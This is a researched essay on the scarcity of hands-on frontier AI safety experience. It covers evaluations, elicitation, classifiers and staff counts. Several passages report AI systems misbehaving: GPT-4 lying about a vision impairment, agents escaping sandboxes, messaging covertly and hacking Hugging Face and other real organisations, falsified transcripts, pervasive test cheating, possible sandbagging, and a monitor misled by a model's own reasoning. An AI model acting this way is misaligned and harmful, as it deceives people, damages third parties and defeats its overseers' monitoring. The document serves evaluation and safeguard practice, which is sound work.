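# The shortage of people with hands-on frontier AI safety experience, and the case for smaller developers working with established labs and evaluators

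## Frontier AI safety work and how it became a specialism

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023, but newer models have since overtaken it. Developers make such a model by training it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then training it further to give answers people prefer. They don't specify its abilities one by one, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it, and some of the abilities they find are dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's public account of the model's risks, reports that GPT-4 sometimes saved early testers several hours of research into unconventional weapons with no loss of accuracy.

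Frontier AI safety work means finding abilities in AI models that could cause serious harm, and preventing that harm. Few people have done this work on the most advanced models, and most of them are employed by a handful of companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Any other company that sets out to build or adapt a powerful model therefore starts without their experience.

### Tests, safeguards and the rule that joins them

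In this field, an evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Most companies that publish a safety policy are concerned about the same few threats: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists these as the most common.

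A poor score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. To bring out an ability, which is called elicitation, testers search for the prompts that work best, give the model tools, let it try many times or train it further on the task. Even experienced companies make mistakes in elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its first year under a safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

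A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users ask, monitoring use, and protecting the weights (the model's trained parameters) from theft.

If tests show that a model can do X, a frontier safety policy requires safeguard Y to be in place before the developer proceeds. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could coach a would-be terrorist in biology. The developer would have to ensure that no user, including its own staff, could get that help, and that no one could steal the weights. If it could not prevent users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as best it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved.

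OpenAI applied such a rule in the summer of 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only the goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements, cut back the model's access to networks and tools, and began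 to monitor every use of it as an agent, including in training. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Company officials told reporters that they had made Astra less likely to carry out harmful cyber requests and would release it first to a limited group, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

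OpenAI acted in August on "cannot rule out", well before it was sure. Such uncertainty is normal. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its own policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Applying even an if-then rule therefore requires someone to judge how much weight a result deserves, and that judgement is a large part of what a newcomer lacks.

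### Research, evaluation and product safeguards

People often use "AI safety experience" to cover three different jobs. Safety research looks for methods and findings that apply to many models, such as how to train a model to be honest about its own actions or how to stop it from earning high scores in training without doing what its developers intended. Evaluation means reaching a judgment about a particular model, usually against a deadline. Putting safeguards into a product means building systems that must work continuously on live traffic, even as people try to get around them.

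Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stronger safeguards illustrates that last job. The company would vet users who needed looser limits, such as safety testers. Classifiers (small models that score text for danger) would check requests and answers while the answers were still being written. In a slower second check, a cheap model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a better one. The company would also have a standing procedure for patching each new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and retraining the classifiers. OpenAI built something comparable for its own research in 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to halt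 the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Experience in one of these jobs carries over only in part to the others, so a company that hires one respected safety researcher may well have filled only one of three posts. A researcher may have shown in an experiment that a classifier catches harmful requests, but never had to decide how many innocent users it may block or how long it may delay an answer. Evaluators try to elicit a model's most dangerous behaviour, which is poor practice for keeping a filter up to date. The engineer who runs the filter knows a good deal about attackers but may never have designed a test of whether a model can do AI research unaided. Evaluators also specialise by subject. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told TIME that it began with models' ability to act on their own partly because this takes less specialised knowledge than biosecurity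 testing.

### From GPT-4 to inspection inside the company

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. She started one, ARC Evals, within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). That August, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4. It eventually recruited more than 50, and gave ARC early access as part of the same effort.

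ARC tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. The testers placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They tested the model on component tasks such as phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. In the best-known episode, a TaskRabbit worker who had been asked to solve a CAPTCHA asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. Overall, though, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself.

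ARC reached that finding with limited access. It could not train the model further on the tasks, and it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both. METR, the testing team, later asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and nobody had formally expected its results to affect the release. The work's lasting product was its method. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) studied the threat under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" and argued that measuring it could guide decisions on security and monitoring.

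Safety policies followed within months. Anthropic's first one took effect on 19 September 2023, and a week later ARC Evals published its general case for "responsible scaling policies". It asked that each policy specify the dangerous abilities that would set the limit, the protections needed, the tests, the response if protections fell behind, and some way for outsiders to check. That December, OpenAI published its framework and ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit named METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025. A company can evidently write a policy before it has worked out how to do the testing the policy requires. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve policies commit to eliciting a model's full abilities when testing it; those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and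 NVIDIA do not.

Governments were meanwhile setting up their own testing bodies. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 29 countries including the US and China declared that developers of the most powerful systems have a responsibility to test them for safety. Britain and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government worked with METR when it began testing. Officials and testers openly acknowledged that they had little to work with, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready".

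Parts of the voluntary system have since become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to show how its practices line up with both. The companies' own policies, however, are still changing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a company that paused alone would only lose its place to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought this made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. On balance they still favoured the new policy, because it kept existing protections, added regular public risk reports, and replaced a promise they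 had doubted Anthropic would keep. By July the policy had been revised again, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A newcomer that copies a published policy may therefore adopt commitments that the original company has already dropped.

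The largest change since 2023 is that testers have begun to examine how AI companies use their models internally. Early evaluations took place just before a model's public release. In January 2025 METR argued that this was too late, because a model can do harm while it is still private: someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may act against its developer's wishes during training or internal use. A year later METR tried assessing companies' internal use of AI instead of one model at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission,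 but could not have made it very hard to shut down. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without notice, so the exercise fell short of an inspection.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supported this argument. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test timed for release could not have prevented this, because the harm came from testing. OpenAI stopped one form of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of risk assessment, which METR ran between August and October. METR's updates record that its staff also spent weeks that year inside Anthropic and OpenAI, attacking the systems that monitor the companies' agents.

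### What makes a developer "smaller"

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are established labs because each has taken several frontier models through safety testing with its own staff. A smaller developer is a company that trains or substantially modifies advanced models without a large, experienced safety team. The distinction is based on experience, so a smaller developer may be well funded.

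Magic, a startup that builds coding models, promised in its policy to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities, with advice from experts, before it deployed a frontier coding model. The promise was sensible, but it also shows that the tests did not yet exist. A large company that came late to frontier models can be in much the same position. It can pay for computing power and salaries immediately, but its staff have not been through several rounds of testing and release. Published policies reveal little about who is on the team, so outsiders can't easily tell which late entrants lack this experience.

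Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a harder version of the problem because they cannot recall a release, and whoever runs a copy can leave out the filters and monitoring. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, without the developers' involvement, but only after release, too late to affect the decision to release them. Firms that further train someone else's model may assume that the original developer has done the safety work. OpenAI's caution about the GPT-4 tests applies to these firms too. Further training on a task can change how well a model performs it, so the earlier results may not describe the firm's final model.

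METR predicted in 2023 that people who had put a safety policy into practice would become "immensely valuable" to regulators who might hire them. Smaller developers now need these people too, and must decide whether to build their own safety teams, seek help from an outside evaluator or an established lab, or do both.

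## What practitioners learn by testing and safeguarding a frontier model

Practitioners are people who have personally run safety evaluations or built safeguards on frontier models. Much of what they know is how tests can mislead. For example, suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at writing code, and wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network without human help.

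### Setting the test

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack, how, and which step they cannot manage today. Security experts usually help to write it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the frontier developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three ways to test a model against the threat model. The method that needs the fewest resources is to compare the model's scores on standard tests with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests only the step that attackers cannot manage today. A threat simulation plays through a large part of the attack.

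Comparing a new model with an older one known to be safe suits many smaller developers, because a consistently weaker model probably adds little risk. Newcomers tend to trust this comparison too much. If the older model was safe only because of its filters, the comparison holds only if the new model has similar ones, which nobody can guarantee for an open-weight model. A new ability, such as operating a computer, can also enable harm in ways that general scores do not reflect. Practitioners therefore first check what the new model can do that the old one could not do at all, before looking at the scores.

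Testing a strong coding model requires a full attack simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the one it built in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI also has 95 narrower tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If a model fails the simulation, its results on these tasks may still show that it is getting close to passing.

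Beginners often use a public set of questions instead because it is readily available. But the model may have seen the answers in training, and knowing facts about security is different from being able to carry out an attack. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for harder tests. It asked applicants to keep some tasks private and to measure the difference between scores on the public and private ones. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably seen them before.

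Tasks can also be broken. When a model scores zero, a practitioner checks whether any person or machine has ever solved the task, whereas a newcomer concludes that it is too hard for the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some tasks in the set were accidentally impossible, which had consequences beyond the score.

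Interpreting a model's score requires knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR works out a model's time horizon, which is how long a task the model can finish half the time. The usual mistake is to compare the model with whoever is in the office. Open Philanthropy wanted both professionals and novices in the comparison, with proper tools, incentives, time and training. If the experts had worse tools than the model, its lead over them partly reflects the tools. AISI estimates that its simulated attack would take 20 hours of human work, which gives only a rough sense of scale.

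### Elicitation

Once the tasks are ready, the testers have to get the model to do its best on them. In a hypothetical example, the developer gives the model a basic set of tools, and it completes the simulated attack on 5% of attempts. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards if an attacker who can try ten times would probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one success is about 40%. The developer concludes that the model is below the limit.

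Then an experienced colleague reads some of the failed attempts and sees that the model keeps losing track of what it has already tried. She gives it a place to keep notes and a better tool for running commands, and its success rate rises to 20%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is now about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). The model has not changed, but the policy now requires safeguards that the company was about to do without.

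Small samples make this error more likely. A team that runs the weaker setup only ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and may report that the model cannot do the task. By the usual 95% standard, ten failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 26%. The assumption that attempts are independent also needs checking. A model that fails at the same obstacle every time gains little from a tenth attempt, and a real attacker may not get ten attempts if the first one sets off an alarm. Practitioners therefore look at where attempts fail before they multiply probabilities across attempts.

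Measured gains have been at least as large as the hypothetical one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Newer models need less help, but the number of attempts still affects the result. In AISI's 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. At that rate, a team that ran the simulation once would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure.

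The setup affects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the tools and instructions from the ordinary ChatGPT product, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but someone who tested only the product could have missed the problem almost entirely.

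A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. Practitioners therefore count refusals separately from failures, and ask for a version without the usual guardrails, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to spot. Beth Barnes of METR told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that a model with a long hidden train of thought could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and do a mediocre job on purpose. She didn't think this likely, but said the test would give the same result whether the model was weak or hiding its ability, so it added little to what the testers already believed.

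Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better tools or more training might always bring it out. The logic is right, but this limit matters less for misuse because, as they note, testers need only find what human attackers could find. Testers can also have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a model without safety training. An open-weight release removes that advantage, because attackers can then modify the model as freely as the testers did.

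### Reading what the model did

A hacking test has to run in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can do no damage. Experienced testers first try to escape the sandbox themselves, rather than trusting its "no internet" setting as a novice would. They also list every service the sandbox shares with other systems, because the model could escape through any of them.

After the test, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of the model's reasoning and actions. Beginners read the score and perhaps a few failures, but practitioners are more suspicious of successes, especially quick ones, and check how the model got the answer. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It has also built an automated monitor for cheating, which it defines as breaking the rules of the task or going outside its scope. AISI revised the monitor several times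 to cut false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

Practitioners can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out as well. Transcripts can also be false. In the Hugging Face case, agents found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and investigators found small falsifications of this sort in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Network logs are a useful check because the model does not write them.

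When a model cheats on a test, the tester has to decide how to score the attempt. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said that none of these figures was a robust measurement, though an inexperienced team would probably have published one of them. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not be able to automate AI research fully.

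Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast, a trade news site. The newer model may notice tests just as often and mention them less, so the lower rate is not necessarily an improvement. AISI has tried to separate these possibilities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI lab and examined both how often they distinguished tests from real use unprompted and how well they could do so. METR has a similar worry about misbehaviour in general. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it, and said that a future model with far fewer visible faults might concern it more.

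The last step is to say what the result shows. Where a beginner would write that the model cannot break into a company network, a practitioner writes that it did not do so with the tools and number of attempts tested, and adds what an attacker might have that the testers lacked. The evidence can support a firm conclusion and still leave a gap. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still asked for deeper work on whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

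### Building a filter

If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer needs a safeguard. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Developers often filter requests with a classifier, as Anthropic planned to do in 2024.

The filter learns from examples, but few real ones exist. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, dealt with this by writing down what users may and may not ask about, then having a language model produce examples of both. Newcomers neglect the harmless examples. If every question about viruses in the training data is dangerous, the filter will learn to treat the word "virus" as dangerous. Practitioners therefore add many harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a nursing student's question about how an infection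 spreads or an administrator's about weaknesses in her own network.

Even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because nearly all requests are harmless. To take invented numbers again, suppose a service gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in 50 would be correct. Cutting the false refusal rate to 0.05% would reduce the harmless total to about 500, few enough for a person to review each one. Beginners miss this problem because they test the filter on a balanced set, half dangerous and half harmless. Experienced engineers first run it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and count the requests it would have blocked.

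False alarms are harder to manage with agents. If a filter checks every step of a long coding job and raises a false alarm on one step in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm over 500 steps is 39%. A user may tolerate an occasional refused question, but not losing two jobs in five. The team therefore has to decide whether an alarm should end the job, pause it, or trigger a second check.

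That second check also keeps costs down. If a careful filter costs ten times as much per request as a crude one, a team can run the crude filter on everything and pass on only the 2% of requests that look suspicious. The average cost is then 1.2 times that of the crude filter alone. But the careful filter never checks what the crude one misses, so the crude one has to be set to flag too much rather than too little. When filters check the model's answers, users have to wait longer if the check starts only once the answer is complete. A filter that checks the answer as the model writes it may cut it off halfway.

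Attackers reword a request until something gets through the filter, and they share what works. A beginner measures only how many known attacks the filter stops, which misses these new ones. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on the first version that Sharma and colleagues built, no outside tester found one method that worked on all the forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These figures are for one company's system at the start of 2025. A newcomer can learn from them to measure strength, cost and false refusals together, because it is easy to improve any one of them by making the others worse.

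A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic later replayed its 2026 testing incidents to see which of its safeguards would have caught them. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. A monitor that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the model's reasoning would have missed the worst one, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this.

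### When the test does the harm

Testers turn such filters off to see what a model can do by itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which are among the most experienced organisations in the field, all disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations.

OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately and without the internet, but they all fetched software from the same internal service, and through it they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, concluded that the agents'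 main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Impossible tasks caused much of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Training probably made this worse. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run used to develop the main model, and that the training rewarded them.

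OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared service to pass messages and move around the network, but the people on call advised that the evaluation could continue. After agents brought the service down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in. Several people at OpenAI had known part of the explanation weeks earlier, but the managers in charge of the response had not understood what the messages meant.

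The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved test environments from the same specialist outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company had checked. One model attacked a real business that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The third broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

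Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had rerun parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model still attacked. It held back only when the evidence was unambiguous. An experienced team had trusted a model's account of itself, which AISI warns against in its work on cheating. The company had also missed a batch of records. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

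AISI's own incident differed in that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had switched off some filters, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

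These cases weaken the simple argument that a smaller developer should leave dangerous tests to experts, but they also give such a developer little reason to run the tests alone. Anthropic and AISI had security staff, complete records and the means to search them. OpenAI could bring in outside investigators, who used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyse the transcripts. A company without these resources might have the same accident and never learn of it. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings had noticed the break-in.

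### How much of this can be written down

A smaller developer can learn from documents whatever practitioners can write down. If much of their skill is tacit, meaning that people pick it up by working beside those who have it, the developer also needs contact with practitioners.

The sociologist Harry Collins made the classic case for tacit knowledge in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that nobody had built a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with people from a laboratory that already had one, though even contact didn't always help. Some details had never appeared in print because the people who had them right did not know they mattered. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found something similar when they interviewed designers of nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge,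 Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that the designers depended on judgement built up through experience and testing. If a generation passed without anyone doing the work, part of the ability to design weapons could be lost, even though the documents survived.

Unlike both crafts, AI evaluation is mostly software, so a developer can copy a test exactly, including its settings, which a laboratory could not do with a colleague's laser. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. METR has published guides on subjects that include analysing a developer's internal incidents and judging whether agents could escape its controls. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a written guide to setting up the model's tools. A checklist could also cover most of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents. It would include testing every route to the internet, making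 sure that the tasks can be solved, telling the model which systems are off limits, and watching the logs while the test runs. Three organisations learned these lessons from incidents that affected other people, and a newcomer can now read them in an afternoon. Anthropic has since added an unsolvable, misconfigured task to its pre-release tests and set requirements for outside partners.

The lesson from 27 June is harder to put on a checklist. OpenAI's staff had an alert, investigated it and correctly traced it to the evaluation, but they didn't see that agents leaving each other notes was a reason to stop. A rule could cover that case now that it has happened, but the next warning will probably look different, and someone will have to recognise it without a rule.

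Another reason to expect documents to fall short is that a team can run a safety test badly without noticing. Collins's scientists could tell when they had failed because the laser did not work. But poor elicitation produces a low score, which a safe model would also get, so a team can repeat the same mistake for years and take its results as good news. Anthropic, for instance, noticed its early lapses in elicitation only when it reviewed its first year.

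A newcomer can correct for this if someone experienced reviews the same evidence. The developer's staff could score a batch of transcripts, have a practitioner score the same batch without seeing their answers, and then discuss the disagreements with the practitioner. If there are few, the guides were adequate. If the practitioner finds cheating or wasted attempts that the staff missed, the company knows which of its earlier results it can no longer rely on.

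## Who has the experience, and how many they are

Nobody knows how many people have hands-on frontier AI safety experience. The field has no licence or register, and the leading labs don't publish the size of their safety teams. Outside counts cover AI safety staff in general, so they include many people who have never tested a frontier model, and they miss some who have.

### Counts of AI safety staff

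The broadest count is a September 2025 survey of the field, which estimated that about 600 people worked full-time in technical safety at some 70 organisations, and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 for technical safety and 100 for the other group. The 2025 figures rest on intuitive guesses at the full-time staff of each organisation the author found, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work.

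The 600 include university groups, theorists who study idealised agents, and staff of training programmes. The three organisations the author classed mainly as evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and AISI) account for only 100. The author used research agendas and papers to estimate the numbers at the leading labs: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. That method misses engineers who keep a filter running but publish nothing. The survey also omits several organisations that test frontier models, including SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit), Irregular (the company that built Anthropic's hacking tests) and Faculty (a British AI company).

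The inputs were rough. An early version listed one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A critic noticed that the author's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times the estimate. The author replied that part of the rise came from switching to a model that counts every organisation at its present size from the day it was founded.

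The other count covers only leading labs. When the labs would not say how many safety staff they had, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or no more than 3.4%. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) likened the investment in these roles to a rounding error.

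According to the full column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. It also defined safety work broadly, from aligning models with human values to preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number because safety work is spread across its teams.

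Glass.ai's number for Anthropic is three times the survey's, although the two counts are only six months apart. Growth explains some of the difference, but differing definitions probably explain more. Neither count is based on whether a person has run an evaluation or built a safeguard. The survey may therefore include a theorist who has never worked with a frontier model, and both counts may miss an infrastructure engineer who built half of a monitoring system.

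Asking the companies directly has not worked much better. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies how many technical staff were on each safety team for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but left out the numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. The index's reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so probably few of the 373 people Glass.ai counted work there.

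Job advertisements don't show how many people have this experience either. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research of every kind made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, but they warned that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

### A rough range for practitioners

The remaining option is to take the best staff figure for each organisation and guess what share of those people have done frontier safety work themselves. This is crude, but it shows the order of magnitude.

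For the four labs, the low case assumes that a third of the people Glass.ai identified are practitioners and the rest do research or other safety work. To allow for the labs' complaint, the high case assumes that Glass.ai missed as many people as it found, and that two-thirds of the doubled total are practitioners (373 × 2 × 2/3 ≈ 497). There is no current figure for Meta. The 2025 survey listed five people in Meta's newest safety group, which was just starting at the time, so the range here is 10 to 50.

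AISI has roughly 100 employees, according to a New York Times report that also ran in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Some of them work on policy or operations. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI had fewer than about 33. METR's website listed 27 technical staff in November 2026, not counting its leaders.

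The latest figures for five other organisations come from the 2025 survey: Goodfire (29), which studies the inner workings of models; Apollo Research (19); Transluce (15), which builds tools for examining models; Redwood Research (10); and Gray Swan (3), an AI security company. The low case halves their total of 76 because some of their staff do only research, and the high case doubles it because most of these organisations were young and growing. The figures for SecureBio, Irregular and Faculty are guesses.

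| Organisations | Starting figure | Practitioners, low | Practitioners, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | 373 safety staff | 124 | 497 |
| Meta | 5 in 2025 | 10 | 50 |
| UK AISI | About 100 employees | 50 | 80 |
| CAISI | Fewer than about 33 employees | 10 | 30 |
| METR | 27 named technical staff | 20 | 35 |
| Goodfire, Apollo, Transluce, Redwood, Gray Swan | 76 in 2025 | 38 | 152 |
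| SecureBio, Irregular, Faculty | None | 15 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **267** | **904** |

A reasonable estimate is several hundred people, and probably fewer than a thousand. About half of either total depends on the labs' staff numbers, which only the labs know. The range leaves out former practitioners, most Chinese developers, and large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. It also leaves out specialists who test a model once, such as the more than 50 whom OpenAI recruited for GPT-4. Including everyone who has ever done such one-time testing could push the total well past a thousand.

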